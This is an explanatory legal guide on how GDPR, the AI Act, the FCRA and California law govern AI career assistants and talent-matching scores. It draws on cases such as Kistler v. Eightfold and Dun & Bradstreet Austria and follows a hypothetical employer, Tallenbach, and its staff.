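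Article 28 of the GDPR requires an employer to have a contract with every processor, setting out the subject, duration and purpose of the processing and the kinds of data. The contract must also require the vendor to keep the data confidential and secure, help the employer answer employees' requests about their data, and allow audits. If the contract lets the vendor use the data "for its own business purposes", the vendor is a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

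The contract should ban the vendor from training, adjusting or testing any model on Tallenbach's employee data, including data without names. Some vendors make such use a condition of the service, as Workday does for its matching features. An employer that cannot remove the condition has to justify the use separately or choose another product.

Some vendors add information to employees' profiles from professional networks, code-sharing sites or data brokers. This information may be about a different person with the same name, and employees don't expect a training tool to search for them online. Tallenbach allows only data from its own systems and from the employee.

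Employee data leaves the EU when a vendor stores it on a server in the United States, and also when the vendor's support staff outside the EU open it on a server in Frankfurt. An American company certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework may receive the data without further permission. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the claimant appealed, so the contract should also include the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, which would apply if the framework became invalid. An employer that relies on those clauses has to check whether the law of the receiving country undermines them.

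Article 28 lets the employer choose whether the vendor deletes or returns the data when the contract ends. Tallenbach needs both. It wants a usable copy of employees' confirmed skills, and then it wants everything else deleted, including match scores, memories, numerical vectors and backups. The vendor must also pass this instruction to its subcontractors.

The table turns these points into clauses, with examples of wording that should make a buyer ask questions.

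| Subject | Clause to look for | Wording to question |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Vendor acts only on documented instructions, with a list of data and purposes | "and for our legitimate business purposes" |
| Training | No training or testing of models on customer data, with or without names | "to improve our services" |
| Outside data | No information about employees from other sources | "enriched profiles" |
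| Subcontractors | Named list, notice of changes, right to object | "affiliates and partners" |
| Transfers | Countries of storage and of remote access; standard clauses as a fallback | "wherever we operate" |
| End of contract | Return, then deletion of all copies and inferred data by a fixed date, with written confirmation | "in line with our retention policy" |
| Evidence | Audits, results of bias tests, help with impact assessments | "available on request where appropriate" |
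| Liability | A limit that reflects the number of people profiled | "limited to fees paid in the last 12 months" |

If the assistant costs €60 per employee, Tallenbach pays €120,000 a year. If the vendor copied the wrong data and every German employee could claim what MK received, Tallenbach would face claims of €300,000, and the limit on the vendor's liability would leave Tallenbach to pay €180,000 of that itself.

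Epstein Becker Green advises employers to check what a vendor promises about bias testing and whether it will cooperate with audits, and warns that a contract that is silent on these points is a risk. Evidence can be hard to get after a dispute begins, so a buyer should ask for test results before signing and secure the right to run its own tests. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about alleged discrimination in software that screens job applicants, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that lawyer-client privilege may protect bias tests the company prepared at its lawyers' direction, although the other side can still seek the facts about how the tools performed. Vendors can also share responsibility, since the court allowed a claim that Workday is directly liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools to proceed.

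### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

An American lawsuit against Eightfold, the vendor that proposes a "digital twin" of each employee, also centres on outside data. The plaintiffs argue that a software company that scores people for employers is legally much like an agency that runs background checks. If they are right, the people it scores have rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

#### The law behind the claim

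Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, when private companies were compiling files on millions of Americans. One company's files covered 45 million people and included notes on drinking and adultery that came largely from conversations with neighbours. The Act regulates "consumer reports", which need not concern credit. They include any information from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that serves as a factor in employment decisions. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to others.

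An employer that wants a consumer report must first tell the person in a separate document and get their written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must send them a copy and give them a chance to dispute it. The agency that supplies the report must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, show people their files on request and investigate disputed entries.

#### The complaint

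Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) in a California state court on 20 January 2026, on behalf of themselves and other applicants. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the nonprofit Towards Justice.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for several jobs at PayPal, through web addresses that included "eightfold.ai/careers", but got no interviews. She says she never received a separate notice about a report, a copy of one or a chance to correct it. Bhaumik, who has more than ten years' experience in project management, also applied to companies that use Eightfold.

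Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. According to the complaint, which relies largely on the company's own publications, the software first compares the meaning of the CV and the job description. It then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely next job titles, the chance that she would join such a company, and her similarity to the hiring manager and to high performers in the job. Finally, it combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of earlier pairs of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. The plaintiffs say employers typically look only at applicants with scores near the top.

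They also allege that Eightfold draws on LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sources, and collects social media profiles, location data and records of online activity. They say it keeps applicants' data and can reuse it to evaluate other people. Most of these points matter because a company that "assembles" information from many sources looks more like a reporting agency than one that sorts an employer's own files.

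The FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and courts can add punitive damages. The plaintiffs also rely on a stricter Californian law on investigative reports, which provides at least $10,000 per person, although that minimum does not apply in class actions.

#### Eightfold's reply

Eightfold denies the allegations and moved the case to federal court (No. 3:26-cv-1768), according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it makes software which employers build into their own systems to analyse information that applicants supply (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its last brief, in July, the company added that it neither compiles files on applicants from outside sources nor sells reports. It accepted that the FCRA applies regardless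 of the technology an agency uses, but argued that the statute "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information" (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

The argument has some force. A spreadsheet's maker does not become a reporting agency when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applications, and the same might seem true of the maker of a program that does this sorting with better statistics. The Act also exempts reports that contain only information about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. The court will have to decide whether this exemption helps Eightfold.

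But much depends on facts the parties dispute. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy mentions LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources for candidates' profiles. At this stage a judge must normally assume that properly pleaded facts are true, so a denial will not end the case by itself. Some of the allegations about Kistler, including the one on location data, rest only on "information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs do not yet have direct evidence.

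The suit also mixes two uses of outside data. Adding Kistler's LinkedIn page to her profile collects information about her in a way that training a model on a billion other careers and applying it to her CV does not. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the Act, took the plaintiffs' side on both. As Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) reports, the Bureau stated that the FCRA often governs reports and scores that employers obtain from third parties for decisions on hiring, promotion, reassignment or retention. It also thought that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could count as assembling information. The Trump administration withdrew this guidance in 2025, so the court has to interpret the unchanged statute without the agency's help.

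Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the more a product assesses a person's qualities, rather than just organising facts such as job titles and dates, the stronger the case that its output is a consumer report. A prediction of how likely someone is to accept an offer falls well towards the assessment end.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard oral arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case around the end of that month. If she lets the suit go ahead, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that Eightfold broke the law.

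#### What it could mean for internal profiles

Kistler and Bhaumik were job applicants, so a ruling in their case would not decide whether the FCRA covers a talent marketplace. But the Act's definition of "employment purposes" includes promotion, reassignment and retention, and the plaintiffs say employers also use Eightfold's tool for those decisions. A vendor's score that influences who becomes a team leader could therefore fall under the same rules.

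Internal tools differ mainly in where their information comes from. A vendor that analyses only the employer's records and what employees type has a better argument that it is simply processing the employer's files. That argument is weaker if the vendor adds outside profiles or pools data from many customers. Tallenbach's contract bans outside data, so the strongest part of the plaintiffs' case largely doesn't apply to its assistant. But the vendor may have trained the model on other companies' staff before Tallenbach became a customer, and under the withdrawn guidance that could have been enough to defeat the vendor's argument.

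If the courts eventually took that view, Tallenbach would need Luis Ortega's written permission before obtaining a match score and using it to reject him for the team leader job. It would also have to give him a copy of the score and time to dispute it before the rejection became final. If the company and its vendor wilfully broke these rules once for each of the 500 Californian employees, damages would range from $50,000 to $500,000, plus any punitive damages.

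Tallenbach can reduce this risk without waiting for the judge to rule. It can ask the vendor to state in writing where the data behind each score comes from, including the data used to train the model. Before it confirms the rejection of a Californian applicant, it can also send them a copy of any score the manager saw and the name of someone who can correct it.

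## What employees can find out, correct and claim

Employees need to see their profile to correct it or to show that it lost them a job. The GDPR therefore requires employers to tell staff about the profile, give them a copy on request, and correct or delete what is wrong. Employees can complain to a regulator or sue if their employer doesn't comply. California gives employees similar rights to information and correction but very limited rights to sue.

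### Reading the notice

Employers have to explain what they do with personal data without being asked. Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that people supply themselves, and Article 14 covers data the employer gets in any other way. The CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 14 also covers data an organisation generates itself. A notice that mentions only "information you provide" therefore leaves out match scores and inferred skills.

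Jutta Kern should check the privacy notice for the purpose of each use, the sources of the data, the recipients and the retention periods. Because the notice is the same for everybody, she can learn from it that the assistant infers skills from chats, but not that it inferred a management skill from her remark about the rota. To find that out, she has to make an access request.

### Asking for a copy

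Article 15 entitles Kern to a copy of her data and to information about its purposes, recipients, sources and retention. She doesn't have to use a form or give a reason, and the first copy is free. The employer must answer within a month. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it has to explain the delay within the first month. Kern emails Tallenbach on Tuesday 12 January 2027, seven weeks before she opts out, so the employer's answer is due by 12 February.

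An employee is entitled to a copy of her match scores and inferred skills, because they are personal data about her even though software produced them. She cannot demand the model itself, which is not data about her. The copy must be intelligible, as the CJEU held in a 2023 case about the Austrian agency CRIF, so a file of 300 unexplained numbers would not be enough.

Kern can also request her chat logs, including messages she has deleted from her screen but that compliance staff can still find. Tallenbach may black out details about other people. According to a legal roundup on Mondaq, a French appeal court held that employees cannot use access requests to get wholesale copies of work emails. An employer might cite that ruling to object to handing over whole chats, but the comparison is weak because work emails mostly concern the company's business, while a coaching chat mostly concerns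 the employee.

Kern may also want to know who has looked at her profile. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that a person can find out when and why staff consulted her data. She can learn the staff's names only if she needs them to exercise her rights, and the court must then take the staff's rights into account.

### When an employer can refuse

An employer may refuse a request, or charge for it, only if the employer can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

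Under the CJEU's *Brillen Rottler* judgment (2026), even a first request for access to personal data can be excessive. A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run optician in Germany and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested access and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. The Court held that an employer or other controller may refuse a request if it proves that the person's aim was to create the conditions for a compensation claim rather than to check how it uses the data. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to supply the data and how soon the request followed, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026).

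Kern uses the assistant provided by her employer, Tallenbach, and wants to know what it has inferred about her. She would still be entitled to an answer if she were preparing a genuine claim over the loss of her job. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The case is harder if an employee sends a long request the day after severance talks fail, but the employer would have to prove that checking the data was not her purpose.

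### Explaining an automated decision

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case began when a mobile phone company refused a contract to a woman known as CK. An automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford €10 a month. When she asked for the reasons, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

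An Austrian court found that the agency had explained too little. A second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value of each factor in her case, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The second court asked the CJEU how much explanation the GDPR requires.

The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let a person see which of her data the software used. A complex formula or a description of every step does not qualify, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

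Suppose that Kern applied for the data analyst job in November 2026, before Tallenbach changed its hiring procedure. She scored 0.82, the applicant in fifth place scored 0.85, and no manager read her application. Tallenbach should explain that the assistant compared her skills with the job's, that it had added management to her profile because of a remark in a chat, and that without that addition she would have scored 0.96 and reached the shortlist. Sending her the formula for cosine similarity would be accurate but would not help her understand why she missed the shortlist.

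This right to an explanation applies to decisions that software makes alone, which Article 22 covers. If a manager reads every application without seeing the scores, Kern can still get her scores, but the GDPR does not clearly entitle her to an explanation of how the software calculated them.

#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a fuller answer would reveal its trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

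Tallenbach therefore cannot answer Kern just by saying that the scoring method belongs to its vendor. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to hand over the information, or it will have nothing to show the authority.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

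Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not require the software to decide alone. It could therefore help an employee whose manager read her application but relied on her score, while the GDPR's right to an explanation may not. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the argument that it will have limited effect because of the GDPR. That is probably true of fully automated decisions, but career tools more often advise a manager, and Article 86 adds protection in those cases.

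The start date of the right to an explanation is open to dispute. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the July amendments left the article's wording unchanged. An employer could argue that the right depends on the high-risk category, whose rules start in December 2027, and that older systems such as Tallenbach's may be exempt. Tallenbach can avoid this dispute by explaining its decisions to anyone who asks.

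### Kern's five questions

A vague request for "all my data" often gets a vague answer. Kern asks:

1. Please send me a copy of everything the career assistant holds about me, including inferred skills, match scores, chats and saved memories.
2. Which record or message did each inferred skill come from, and on what date?
3. Which companies have received my data, and when and why did Tallenbach's staff open my profile?
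4. Did software rank or reject me for any job without a person reading my application? If so, what different data would have changed the result?
5. What do you use each item for, when will you delete it, and do you hold any prediction about my health, my mood or my chance of resigning?

| Question | Complete answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | A readable file with her skills and their levels, her current match scores and 30 days of chats, and confirmation that the memory feature is off | "You can see your data in your profile." |
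| 2. Sources | "Management, 0.6, from your chat about the rota on 9 November 2026" | "Our AI considers a range of signals." |
| 3. Recipients | The names of the vendor and its hosting company, and a list of dates on which managers opened her profile, with the vacancy each was filling | "Authorised staff and trusted partners" |
| 4. Decisions | "Yes, for the data analyst job. You scored 0.82 and needed more than 0.85. Without the management skill you would have scored 0.96." | "Managers make all final decisions." |
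| 5. Use and predictions | A purpose and deletion date for each item, and "We hold no such predictions" | "We keep data only as long as necessary." |

The evasive answers could all be true. A manager did make the final choice for the analyst job, but only from the five people on the shortlist. Kern should reply by quoting the question Tallenbach has not answered and setting a short deadline. This will also give her a clear record if she complains.

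### Correcting a fact and correcting a prediction

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. Facts are simple to correct. If Kern's record omits a laser safety course, she sends the certificate and Tallenbach adds the course. While Tallenbach checks, she can require it to stop using the disputed entry. Tallenbach must also tell everyone who received the wrong data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

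An inferred skill lies between a fact and an opinion. Tallenbach can check whether Kern has managed staff, but "management, 0.6" is an estimate on a scale the vendor invented. Kern can show that the estimate rests on a misunderstanding, because drawing up a rota for six weeks is not the same as managing a team. Tallenbach should then remove the skill and stop the assistant from inferring it again from the same remark.

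A prediction is harder to correct because the event it predicts has not happened yet. Even afterwards, one person's outcome is little evidence that the prediction was wrong. In the earlier example of a flight-risk score, 28% of the flagged employees left, so most stayed even though the software had made no calculation error. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling give a similar example, in which a computer places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if she never develops it, because it stated only a likelihood.

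The CJEU held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's wrong exam answers are accurate data about what he knew on the day, so he cannot use data protection law to change them later. But he can demand a correction if the examiners mixed up two scripts.

An employee can still challenge a prediction in several ways:

- She can correct the input. If the system recorded six years since her last promotion instead of two, Tallenbach must fix the date and recalculate the score.
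- She can challenge the label. "Will resign" is wrong if the model estimated only a 28% chance.
- She can add a statement to her record, because Article 16 lets people complete data that is incomplete for its purpose.
- She can argue that Tallenbach should not make the prediction at all, by objecting to it or asking for its deletion.

The last of these options is often the best. Kern, for example, might have to reveal the medical treatment that caused her absences to explain why a prediction about them was misleading.

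Article 17 gives employees the right to have data deleted if the employer no longer needs it, has processed it unlawfully, or held it on the basis of consent that the employee has withdrawn. The employer may keep what a law requires or what it needs for legal claims. An employee who may want to challenge a decision should get a copy of her data before she asks for deletion, because deletion could destroy her evidence. She can also ask the employer to store the data for her claim without otherwise using it.

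### The same steps in California

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | One month, plus up to two more | Confirmation within 10 business days; answer within 45 days, plus up to 45 more |
| Free requests for access | No fixed number, but not excessive | Two in 12 months |
| Inferred data | Included | Included |
| Explanation of automated decisions | Article 22 decisions; possibly others under the AI Act | ADMT used for a significant decision, from 1 January 2027 |
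| Correction | Inaccurate or incomplete data | Inaccurate data, unless the employer finds it more likely than not accurate |
| Compensation | For any breach, with proof of harm | Under the CCPA, only for certain data breaches |

California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose the inferences it has drawn about a person, even if it created them internally, but may protect the formula behind them as a trade secret. Luis Ortega, the engineer at Tallenbach's Californian site, can therefore see his skill levels and match scores. If software alone decided on his promotion, he can also ask about the purpose, the logic and how Tallenbach used the output.

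California's correction rules help employees when a vendor adds information from outside. If the employer did not create the information and has no documents to support it, the employee's word may be enough to show that it is wrong.

Ortega also has an older right under section 1198.5 of California's Labor Code, which lets employees inspect and copy personnel records about their performance. The employer normally has 30 days to comply, and owes a $750 penalty if it ignores the request. A skill rating that managers use in appraisals is very probably such a record, though a list of suggested courses may not be.

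### Complaining to a regulator

Kern can complain for free to the data protection authority where she lives or works, or where the breach took place. The authority must tell her about its progress within three months.

In Austria, a single employee's complaint recently stopped an employer from using a tool similar to a career assistant. The employer used software called MyHR to collect feedback on supervisors from their colleagues and showed the results to managers. Its general agreement with the works council did not cover the tool. CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (2026) reports that the Austrian authority upheld the complaint and banned the tool until the two sides signed an agreement. The authority also held that an employer cannot rely on legitimate interests when it has bypassed a required agreement. The ruling concerns Austrian law, and no higher court has tested that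 reasoning in this case.

Italy's regulator fined the company Techpartner €25,500 in October 2026, including €9,500 for taking about nine months to answer a former employee's access request. Techpartner replied only after the regulator had opened an investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines a company EUR 25 500 over employee access rights*. The rest of the fine concerned former employees' email accounts. Belgium's regulator imposed fines of nearly €177,000 in May 2026 over a former worker's mailbox, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Belgium*.

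The Italian regulator has also acted on software that analyses staff. The law firm Schjødt reports that the regulator ordered Amazon to stop processing personal data on more than 1,800 workers at a warehouse in Passo Corese, after inspections in February 2026. The regulator also warned the start-up Myndoor about a Slack add-on that calculates employees' stress. Mondaq's *Analysis of work related stress using AI* says the regulator considers such information off limits to employers, even for prevention. Myndoor had limited employers to statistical results, but PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* reports that this did not satisfy the regulator. The regulator had found no actual violation, so it issued a warning, not a fine.

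Fines over employee data are rare. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Employment* (2026) counts 191 up to May 2026, 40 more than a year earlier. They total about €361 million, of which €290 million is a single fine for transferring drivers' data to the United States. The other 190 average about €373,000. The cases that CMS describes concern data transfers, poor security, internal investigations and surveillance, and none concerns a tool that recommends jobs or courses. Employees may not know enough about their profiles to complain, so fines could be rare even if breaches were common.

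California's privacy regulator fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in September 2025, partly for not telling job applicants about their privacy rights. The case did not involve profiling.

### Suing for damages

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Kern could claim lost pay if a wrong skill in her profile had lost her the analyst job, but she would have to show that she would otherwise have got it, and a place on a shortlist of five would not prove that. Most claims therefore concern non-material damage, such as distress or loss of control over personal data.

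#### Annoyance and loss of control

On 20 February 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court denied compensation to a man over how a former employer had handled his data request. He had worked for the company for one month in 2016. When he asked for his data in 2022, the company replied only after he chased it, and he considered the answer incomplete. He demanded at least €2,000. According to 2B Advice's *BAG on GDPR compensation*, the Duisburg labour court awarded him €10,000, but the appeal court overturned the award and the Federal Labour Court agreed.

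The claimant argued that he was worried about his data and annoyed by the effort of pursuing it. The court required an objectively well-founded fear of misuse. The late answer delayed the information but did not disclose his data to anyone else.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which hears ordinary civil cases, is more generous and accepts loss of control over personal data as damage in itself. In November 2025 it applied this view to a music streaming service whose former processor had failed to delete users' data, part of which later appeared for sale online. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, report that the judges acknowledged conflicting wording in the CJEU's decisions. The judges reasoned that if loss of control were only a cause of damage, and not damage itself, nobody could say what the damage was before the data was misused. An earlier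 hack of the same data could reduce the compensation but not remove the claim.

The employment lawyer Wypych, in *Germany*, advises employers sued in a civil court to ask for a transfer to the labour courts, where employees will find it harder to win. But the two courts disagree mainly about cases in which nobody can point to a leak, a data transfer or secret monitoring. The Federal Labour Court awarded €200 for the unlawful data transfer in the Workday case. In 2024 it also accepted that unlawful surveillance can cause damage through loss of control, according to the German law journal Betriebs-Berater (2024).

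In *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU has since held that a breach of the right of access can lead to compensation, a question the Federal Labour Court had left open, according to CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR*. It also held that uncertainty about whether an organisation has processed one's data can count as damage, if the claimant proves that she suffered it and was not its main cause. The Federal Labour Court had previously held that uncertainty after an unanswered request was not enough on its own, as Betriebs-Berater (2025) reports. In June 2025 the labour court suspended two such cases to await a CJEU ruling on a similar question, according to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 24. Juni 2025* (2025).

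If Tallenbach ignored Kern's request, Kern could now argue that she spent months not knowing what managers could read about her health. Tallenbach could answer that she always knew it was processing her data and was uncertain only about the details. The CJEU's wording leaves room for both arguments. Kern would probably still get no compensation for her annoyance at having to send three reminders.

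In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), the CJEU held that a job applicant's fear or annoyance over a disclosure of his information can be damage if he proves it. A bank employee had mistakenly sent the information to an outsider, who then contacted the applicant. The court added that the bank's degree of fault does not affect the amount of compensation, because compensation is not a punishment.

#### What small awards add up to

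Suppose Tallenbach's vendor keeps a copy of the profiles after the contract ends and somebody publishes it. If all 2,000 employees received €200 each, Tallenbach would owe €400,000. In *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber* (2025), Munich's higher regional court thought €750 appropriate for loss of control through a platform's use of other companies' tools. At €750 each, the total would be €1.5 million.

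The actual bill would probably be much smaller, because each employee must prove that the copy contained her data and that she lost control of it or had good reason to fear misuse. An employee who had already published the same skills on LinkedIn would have a weaker claim, and Allnutt and Becker consider it an open question whether she could claim at all. If the copy contained 1,400 profiles, 500 people sued and 450 of them succeeded, Tallenbach would pay €90,000 at €200 each. Kern might receive more than most if her chat about her treatment were in the copy.

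The cost of suing also deters employees. In German labour courts, each side pays its own lawyer in the first instance even if it wins, so an award of €200 may not cover the fee. Suing makes more financial sense for employees whose union represents them for free, or when a leak is serious enough to justify a larger award.

Under the CCPA, employees can claim money without showing harm only when poor security lets somebody steal certain unencrypted data, including medical information linked to a name. Each affected employee can then claim between $107 and $799, which would total between $53,500 and $399,500 for Tallenbach's 500 Californian employees. An employee whose request the company ignored could not claim anything under that law and would have to complain to the state's regulator.
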